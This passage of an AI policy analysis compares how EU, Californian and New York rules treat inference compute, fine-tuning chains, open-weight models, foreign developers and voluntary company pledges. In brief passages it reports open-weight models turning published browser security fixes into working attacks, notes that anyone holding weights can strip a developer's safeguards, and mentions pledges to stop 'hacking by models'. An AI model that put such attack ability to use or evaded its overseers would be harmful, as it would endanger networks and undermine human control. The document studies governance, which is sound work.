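None of this compute counts toward a training threshold, and *Beyond Training* found no separate duty tied to it in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order or a non-statutory UK code. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubts that the AI Act's reference to computation used for "training" can cover the computation reasoning models use when they answer, unless regulators interpret it quite broadly.

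The gap matters most for models below the threshold. The provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing the model's risks for as long as it is in use, so the provider can take extra inference into account.

One objection is that inference has to be paid for again with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects this to reduce the impact of the first human-level models if they need a great deal of inference to work. The arithmetic supports this for mass use. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt. At two operations per parameter per token, one attempt takes

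2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^5 = 10^16 FLOP

At $1 per 10^18 operations, one attempt costs one cent and 250 attempts cost $2.50. (Real prices would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when answering than when training.) For a service handling 100 million tasks a day, making 250 attempts at each task instead of one would raise the daily bill from $1 million to $250 million, so the service would probably keep the extra attempts for a few customers.

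The objection is weaker for rare, serious harms. An attacker looking for one flaw in one network needs to succeed only once, and a cost of $2.50 or even $2,500 is unlikely to deter them. The cost may also be temporary, because a developer can train the model on its successful answers so that it later needs fewer attempts.

### Software around the model

A company can also connect a model to a web browser, a code editor or other models, and let it plan and act over many steps. The AI Act's strictest general-purpose tier applies to models. Caputo argues that this wording was reasonable when legislators wrote it but fits poorly now that agents and larger systems may be important sources of risk.

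Separate EU rules apply to AI systems based on their purpose, with no compute threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat system and turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model. Most duties under these rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. They also cover only regulated products and listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, so an agent built to find flaws in software might not be covered.

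Agents make purpose harder to establish. An employer might give staff a general assistant with access to the company's systems, and the assistant might start sorting job applicants though nobody set it up to do so. CERRE considers the current rule poorly suited to this case because it assumes that somebody chose the high-risk purpose.

### When everyone is below the line

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a second fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, and a third sells it as an agent with tools and many attempts per task. The combined training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's upper threshold.

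The first company is below that threshold and has only the lower-tier duties. The second used 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third test. The third trained nothing. It may have duties as the provider of a system, but these are mainly about transparency unless the use is high-risk. No company has to evaluate the finished product for systemic risk. None of the three would have duties under California's SB 53.

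The AI Office's consultation draft would have covered the second company. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 for the first time. They supported the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the upper tier by splitting development among themselves. The Commission left the rule out of the final section on modifiers.

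The Commission could still act, because the one-third test is only indicative. It could find that a smaller modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities, treat the second company as a provider and designate its model. But it would first have to find out about the model, and none of the three companies has to notify it. If the second company fine-tuned the model through the first company's online service, the first company might have to add the extra compute to its own total, because under the guidelines control of the parameters may help decide who made the modification.

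After an injury, courts can assign responsibility regardless of the compute totals. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The company that deployed the agent could be liable under ordinary negligence law. To help trace a fault, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same test on it. If the original does not show the fault, something added later probably caused it. Someone harmed by this agent might have to go to court to find out which of the three companies was responsible, whereas investors in a bank's conduit knew before they bought which bank had promised to pay.

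## Open-source exemptions and open-weight models

If the first company in such a chain publishes its model's weights (its parameters), other companies can carry out the later steps without telling it. The EU nevertheless places fewer obligations on some developers that publish weights than on those that keep them private. Legislators deliberately left this gap in the regulatory perimeter, and whether a developer qualifies depends largely on the wording of the model's licence.

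### What the exemption removes

Four provisions of the AI Act favour open-source work, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, if they have a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or fall under Article 50, which requires companies to label AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Most chatbots and image generators come under Article 50, so the exemption does little for them. Article 25(4) frees suppliers of open-source tools from having to assist companies that use those tools to build high-risk systems. It does not extend to general-purpose models, according to the Act's own explanation, reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 89*.

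Articles 53(2) and 54(6) deal with general-purpose models. The table combines the official text as of July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 53*, with the Commission's guidelines.

| Provider's duty | Closed model, lower tier | Open-source model, lower tier | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
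| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The exemption saves a provider some paperwork and, if it is based outside the EU, the cost of a representative. It removes no safety duties, since the lower tier has none and the upper tier gets no exemption. A provider can also lose the exemption after release, when thousands of people may already have copies of the model. If the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, the full set of duties applies as soon as it informs the provider.

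### Four licences

The European Commission's guidelines set three conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The weights must be public, along with information on the model's architecture and usage, including its capabilities and limitations. And the provider must not monetise the model. A licence can still require credit to the original developer, or require people who pass on a modified version to use the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular users.

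A developer might let people use a model for free but require companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get a separate licence. The guidelines list this kind of cap among the terms that disqualify a licence from the open-source exemption, so the developer must meet all the lower-tier duties even though the cap affects only a handful of companies.

Another developer publishes its weights under a permissive licence, one with almost no conditions, and sells access to the same model on its own servers. Under the Commission's reading, this qualifies for the exemption because customers who don't want the paid service can run the model themselves. It would not qualify if the developer's paid or advertising-funded site were the only place to use the model. The Act's own explanation, in DATUREX's *Recital 103*, is stricter. It counts charging for "technical support or other services, including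 through a software platform" as monetisation, which could cover paid hosting. The Commission's reading is more sensible, since otherwise a developer could lose the exemption just by selling help with a free model, but it is not binding. A download form can also disqualify a developer, because the Commission treats collecting personal data for anything other than security as monetisation.

A non-commercial licence does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption because it restricts use. If the developer also sells commercial licences, the model fails the monetisation condition as well. This is slightly odd, because supporting research is one of the EU's reasons for the exemption, and non-commercial licences usually permit research.

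With a small distilled model under a permissive licence, the licence is fine and compute decides the outcome. A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes

6 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is below the EU's 10^23 figure, so the student is probably not a general-purpose model and its developer has none of these duties, whatever the licence. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example is in the lower tier and qualifies for the exemption if the text its teacher wrote is public. If the text is private, the student's total is above 10^25, the Commission presumes systemic risk, and the exemption disappears. For that developer, publishing the training text would remove more duties than publishing the weights. (If the teacher were the developer's own systemic-risk model, the student might share its status anyway.)

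### The case for lighter rules

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* gives the Act's reasons for the exemption, which are that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and related information makes a model transparent.

Considerable evidence supports the first reason. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Open models also compete on price. In September, according to Mozilla, the best one was three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the cost. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test report from the UK's AI Security Institute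 (AISI), lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open models. Researchers outside a company can examine an open model's internals and repeat its tests without asking permission, which they cannot do with a model available only through a paid interface.

The claim about transparency is weaker. Weights let people find out what a model does, but not how its developer trained or tested it. The exemption removes the requirement to document this, including the results of the developer's evaluations. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The EU's legislators recognised this problem for copyright. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, they kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary because an open licence does not necessarily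 reveal what data went into a model. The same reasoning would apply to test results.

### Open weights in US state law

California, New York and Illinois base coverage on compute and revenue, so publishing a model's weights does not exempt it. California requires a frontier developer to publish its release report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025), and publishing the weights presumably counts as deployment. New York exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but that exemption depends on who does the work and why, not on the licence.

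California's concern for open source is easier to see in what it left out of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the bill dropped SB 1047's rule that developers be able to fully shut down a model, a requirement critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state's yearly review of SB 53's definitions must also consider the open-source community's views.

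Some current open-weight models probably fall outside the state laws because they were trained with too little compute. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) lists Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, with 55 billion active parameters. By the 6 × P × D formula, Ergo would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 20 times what DeepSeek used for R1's base model. It would pass the EU's upper threshold with 30 trillion tokens, which is much more plausible.

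For other developers, the duties depend on revenue. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, below the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. Even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and state law applied to a Chinese company, it would owe only the lighter duties. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.AI could become a large frontier developer in January 2029.

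### From release to deployment

Suppose a large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights under a permissive licence. A second company fine-tunes a copy with 1% as much compute. A third builds the fine-tuned model into a tool for ranking job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

| Step | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the weights | All systemic-risk duties, whatever the licence | Release report with a summary of its risk assessment; safety framework |
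| Online repository hosts the files | No provider duties | None |
| Second company fine-tunes with 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider; the bar is 6.7 × 10^25 | Probably none |
| Third company sells the hiring tool | Duties of a high-risk system's provider, once those rules apply | None |
| Employer uses the tool | Duties of a high-risk system's user, once those rules apply | None |

California's law imposes duties only on the first company, while the EU's also imposes them on the third because hiring is one of its listed high-risk uses. Neither law requires the second company to test the model, though that company's fine-tuning may have changed the model's behaviour more than anything the third company did.

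If the original model had been in the EU's lower tier, the exemption would have made the third company's job harder. The company would have to show that its tool met the high-risk rules, but the original developer would not have to give it the documentation meant to help with that, so it would have to rely on whatever information the developer had made public.

The New York governor's memo approving the RAISE Act, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), addresses part of this difficulty. If an incident involves a model that an unaffiliated company has modified, the original developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. The memo refers to a report "if any", so it leaves open whether the developer has to file one.

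### After the copies are public

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, close an account, fix a fault for everyone or switch the model off. When an organisation downloads a model's weights and runs the model itself, it has to manage access controls, logging and monitoring, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. A company with a reputation to protect may do this well, but an attacker has no reason to, and anyone with the weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

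The EU's duties on systemic-risk models still apply when a model's weights are open, and the Commission can now request that a provider recall a model from the market. The provider can remove the files from a repository and stop hosting the model, and other hosts might do the same.

That would have some effect on the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, but holding them in working memory takes at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If the hosts withdrew the model, most people would therefore lose access, but a well-funded group with a copy would not. The effect might not last long, because according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. Downloaded models also never expire, unlike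 a conduit's commercial paper, which had to be renewed every few weeks.

The best time for a safety duty on an open-weight model is therefore before release, when the developer can still test how the model behaves without its safeguards and decide not to publish it. Regulators also get some warning, because open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, and 175 days for Ergo. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open models in early 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, in which case four months could be nearer eight.

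AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. In AISI's December tests on three simulated networks, the open-weight K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Epoch AI reports that another open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. A few months' warning may be enough to protect the most important networks.

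### Open release as avoidance

These tests measure what open models can do, so they cannot show why developers published them. But developers seem to have little incentive to open a model just to avoid duties. Doing so would not remove any duties under the state laws, which are triggered by compute and revenue. In the EU it would remove some documentation duties, but the developer would have to let competitors use the model for free. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes the EU's exclusion as largely formal because the copyright policy and training summary are still required. A bank that set up a conduit saved much more and gave up nothing comparable.

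Developers also have ordinary reasons to publish weights, such as attracting customers for paid hosting. A licence change that matched the rule's timing and scope would be evidence of avoidance. For example, a developer might have removed user caps from its licences soon after the EU's duties began in August 2025, but only for models below 10^25 FLOP, where the exemption applies. Without such evidence, the idea that developers open their models to get around the law is speculation.

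## Developers outside the jurisdiction

Most leading closed models come from American companies and most leading open-weight models from Chinese ones, so European regulators deal largely with foreign developers. California is home to several of the American developers but has little power over a company in Beijing. National borders, which Goodhart and Lastra called porous in finance, are therefore a problem for both Europe and California, and their laws handle the problem differently.

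### How far the laws reach

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's guidelines give downloads, paid interfaces, chatbots and phone apps as examples. Internal use can also count if the model runs a process that is essential to a service for others. A foreign developer that does not release its best model but uses it to run a service for European customers may therefore have duties for that model.

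Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative keeps a copy of the model's documentation, answers the authorities' questions, and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the rules.

A model can also reach Europe inside another company's product. Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it to a Canadian company, which builds it into software and sells that in France. The Commission treats the American company as the model's provider, although it has never sold anything in Europe. The American company can avoid this by excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way". The Canadian company then becomes the provider, and has to notify the Commission,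 evaluate the model for systemic risk and document how the American company trained it. It could hardly do this without the American company's help, and would probably have to choose another model if it couldn't get that help.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained and doesn't mention location. Read literally, the law covers a company in Hangzhou that has trained such a model but never had a Californian customer. A court would be unlikely to apply it that broadly, because California's courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct wholly outside the state, and a US court needs some connection between the defendant and the state to hear a case. Penalties apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A foreign company with no American assets could probably ignore a penalty.

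The EU can impose much larger fines, but it has few people to investigate. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

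DeepSeek shows how hard it is to enforce rules against a foreign developer of open-weight models. After its January 2025 launch, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but the weights stayed on Hugging Face for anyone to download. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, concludes that an authorised representative has little effect once copies of a model are circulating. That is true of the copies, but a representative still gives regulators some influence over a developer that wants to sell its next model in Europe.

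### Four ways to leave

People who say that regulation drives AI abroad may mean any of four things, and the law treats each differently.

| Event | EU AI Act | California SB 53, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| A developer moves its headquarters abroad | Duties continue while it supplies the EU | Duties continue, but are harder to enforce |
| A developer moves a training run abroad | No change | No change, but the state may not be able to get the cloud provider's records |
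| A developer withholds a model from the market | No duties, unless the model arrives by another route | Duties continue, because training triggers them |
| Customers switch to a foreign model | The foreign developer has the provider's duties | The foreign developer has duties if it meets the compute and revenue tests |

No leading developer is known to have moved its headquarters or a large training run to escape an AI safety law. This isn't surprising, since neither move would end the developer's duties under that law.

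Moving abroad could become worthwhile for developers if a country restricted training itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold, backed by limits on research, and warns that researchers might relocate to states that refuse monitoring. A large training run would be harder to move unnoticed than researchers would, because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

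### Models withheld from Europe

The best evidence on withheld models is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The share for the UK was 7%. Together these make 68 cases, apparently counting each market separately, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Some delays were minor. For example, the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, but software developers there could use the model from the first day.

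Companies often cite the AI Act as a reason for delays, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had caused any. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. The UK has nearly the same data protection law, and GovAI attributes the gap between the two markets to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on data protection in the EU. The UK also has no AI Act, but the Act is a less likely explanation because its duties for general-purpose models applied to only the last ten months of the data. Meta gave a similar explanation when it withheld Llama models that handle images from the EU but released them in the UK. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta complained about how long EU regulators took to interpret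 the rules.

GovAI found no public release that was late or missing in either market in the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties were already in force. This counts against the idea that the Act keeps models out of Europe, but the period was short and ended before the Commission could fine anyone.

Companies have withheld some AI products since then. In June, Apple said that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Google has blocked Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK (Constantin, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, 2026). Google gave no reason, but the AI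 Act can't be the whole explanation, because Switzerland and the UK do not apply it.

It is hard to know how far to trust the reasons companies give for delaying products. Many European policymakers believe companies do it to make a political point, according to the think tank CEPA, while the companies say they are being prudent.

A US government order led to the most abrupt withdrawal of 2026. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide about two and a half weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), but the government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations (MLex, 2026).

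### Western companies on Chinese models

Customers can also leave a regulated developer for a foreign one. In September 2026, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 people who make AI decisions at US companies. Menlo estimated that 89% of American companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi receives 61% of the spending, DeepSeek 15% and Z.AI's GLM 11%, compared with 7% for Meta's Llama, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

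The headline figure is easy to misread, because open models receive only 4% of what these companies spend on models, as 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) points out. Chinese open models therefore get about

89% × 4% ≈ 3.6%

of the total. Their share of use is larger because they are cheap. 观察者网 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, and says the open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year. That is presumably a share of tokens, since 19% of tokens at those prices comes to about 4% of spending.

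Other measures of how widely Chinese models are used depend on which customers they cover. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, Chinese models accounted for 55% of tokens in the first full week of November. Far fewer of the businesses whose spending the payments company Ramp tracks use such models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payments to model-serving platforms as a proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. The share of AI-buying businesses that made such payments rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). Ramp found no sign that these models were replacing OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

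The companies that have switched to Chinese models mostly did so to save money. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 staff, had been paying more for Claude than for its employees. It moved to DeepSeek-V4 in June and says its costs fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending nearly in half. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026).

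Lindy and Coinbase had no duties under AI safety law as customers of American developers, so switching did not help them avoid any. But their work now runs on models whose developers, unlike the American ones, do not in practice answer to California's attorney general.

### Push and pull

A survey by The App Association, a trade group, provides some of the support for the view that strict rules push development abroad. According to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones. The group has an interest in lighter rules, and these figures measure product delays rather than relocation. The American figure is also high for a country without a federal AI law, which suggests that many of the companies had other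 regulations in mind.

The opposing argument is that foreign companies will comply with almost any tolerable rule to keep a large market. A developer with $10 billion of worldwide revenue would face a maximum fine of 3% of that, or $300 million, for breaking the AI Act. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, leaving would cost it $2 billion of sales a year, so leaving would make sense only if compliance were extremely expensive. If only 1% came from the EU, it would lose $100 million of sales a year, a third of the maximum fine, and might well leave.

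The large American developers are probably closer to the first case, which is consistent with the decline in delayed releases. A company that gives its weights away has less incentive to serve the European market, because it earns nothing from a download there.

Companies can also withhold products as a bargaining tactic. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, and that companies respond strategically and sometimes try to capture the rules. On this view, Apple's decision to withhold products from the EU is weak evidence of what compliance would cost, because Apple gains if the decision persuades the EU to give way.

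### Two tools from finance

Financial regulators have two ways of reaching foreign firms that they cannot supervise directly. One is to open the market only to firms from countries with equivalent rules. A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if either defaults, can serve EU banks from abroad only if the European Commission has found its home country's rules equivalent to the EU's. The other is to put duties on domestic firms that deal with the foreign one. US banks may not hold accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country. This ban restricts shell banks because they can hardly move dollars without an American account.

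Applied to AI, the two tools might require the following:

| Company | Access conditional on home rules | Duties on intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Sell access to a powerful foreign model only if its developer's country is on an approved list | Identify customers who rent enough chips for a very large training run, and keep records |
| Model host | Block downloads of powerful models from other countries | Ask who trained a model and with how much compute; remove it if a regulator orders this |
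| Deployer | Check a model's status before building on it | Test the model for the intended use, record the version and report incidents |

Equivalence would be difficult to apply to AI because the existing laws differ so much. If the Commission accepted SB 53 as equivalent, the developer of an American model between the two laws' compute thresholds would escape systemic-risk duties in both places. Equivalence decisions can also become political, as in 2019, when the EU let its decision for Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty. Lancieri expects pressure for common AI rules among clubs of like-minded countries, but also conflicting interests that push countries towards isolation. An equivalence test could be used to promote either common rules or isolation.

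Duties on intermediaries look more practical, at least for cloud companies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made them identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. Few customers rent 16,000 chips for two months. A host could check the few models near a compute threshold, but a deployer the size of Lindy could not evaluate a model for systemic risk.

CEPS favours duties on hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face, but notes that downloadable files also spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks. A determined attacker could still get a copy, but most companies would rather pay a platform to run a very large model. A rule for hosts and cloud companies could therefore cover much of the commercial use of Chinese models without their developers' cooperation.

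Such a rule would have a drawback for countries without leading developers of their own. In June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to American models without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as a hedge against such losses. If European hosts had to remove the strongest Chinese models, a European hospital or bank cut off from American models by the US government would have fewer alternatives.

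## Rules and commitments that name developers

A government can name the companies it is worried about instead of measuring compute. A named company cannot escape the rules by training a smaller model or rewriting a licence. But a list covers only the companies on it, and most lists of AI developers so far contain only companies that agreed to join.

### The first lists

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, among them Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and insiders, label AI-generated content and share information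 about risks.

Where the July promises concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others then released, so even this list of developers depended partly on a definition of models. The list also soon went out of date, as it did not include xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, which all started in 2023. Inflection had signed, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its technology. Microsoft had signed too, so the promises still covered those staff, but would not have done so if they had joined xAI.

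The British and South Korean governments assembled a more international list at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. The signatories included xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign, although DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that accepted separate commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

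### Did the signatories keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rest on public information, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't discuss it would get a zero. Companies can reasonably defend a low security score this way, because details can help an attacker, but it is a poor defence for low scores on promises to share information.

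The Seoul promise is easier to check because signatories agreed to publish a framework by a deadline. The evaluation group METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025 from the 20 signatories. Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories were among the eight without one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. Those criteria go beyond what the Seoul text required, so a company could score low without having broken its promise.

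Nobody has the authority to decide whether a company has breached the Seoul commitments. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of doing so by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report. Google said it had honoured the commitments, and the dispute went no further.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is backed by a law. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. Any provider of a general-purpose model can join by emailing a signed form.

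Kroet (2025) reported that the first signatories included 26 companies. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. None of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation was on the list.

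Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, PPC Land reported. In August 2026 Meta did accept a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

The AI Act binds companies such as Meta and xAI whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Who signed the Code therefore matters much less than who signed the Seoul commitments, because a company that did not sign those had promised nothing.

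There is less evidence about whether signatories follow the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the Code. The company was describing its own work, days before the Commission gained the power to fine it.

### Three pledges in ten weeks

Leading developers signed three more agreements in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by models. They also accepted outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major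 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta had rejected Europe's Code a year earlier.

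In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles, and that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

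| List | Who chose the names | How others could join | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | The White House | Further rounds in 2023 and 2024 | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers |
| Seoul, 2024 | UK and South Korean governments, with the companies | Four signed later | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| EU Code, 2025 | The companies themselves | Signed form, at any time | Meta; xAI for two chapters; leading Chinese developers |
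| White House, 2026 | The White House and the companies | No procedure reported | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, all Chinese developers |

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all six agreements, and they are among the developers that California and the EU can most easily reach by law. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which those governments can hardly reach, appear on none of the four lists in the table.

### Covering the company instead of the model

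A law can also single out a few companies by describing them narrowly, without relying on them to volunteer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, who also wrote the 2024 critique of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for selecting companies by their spending. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

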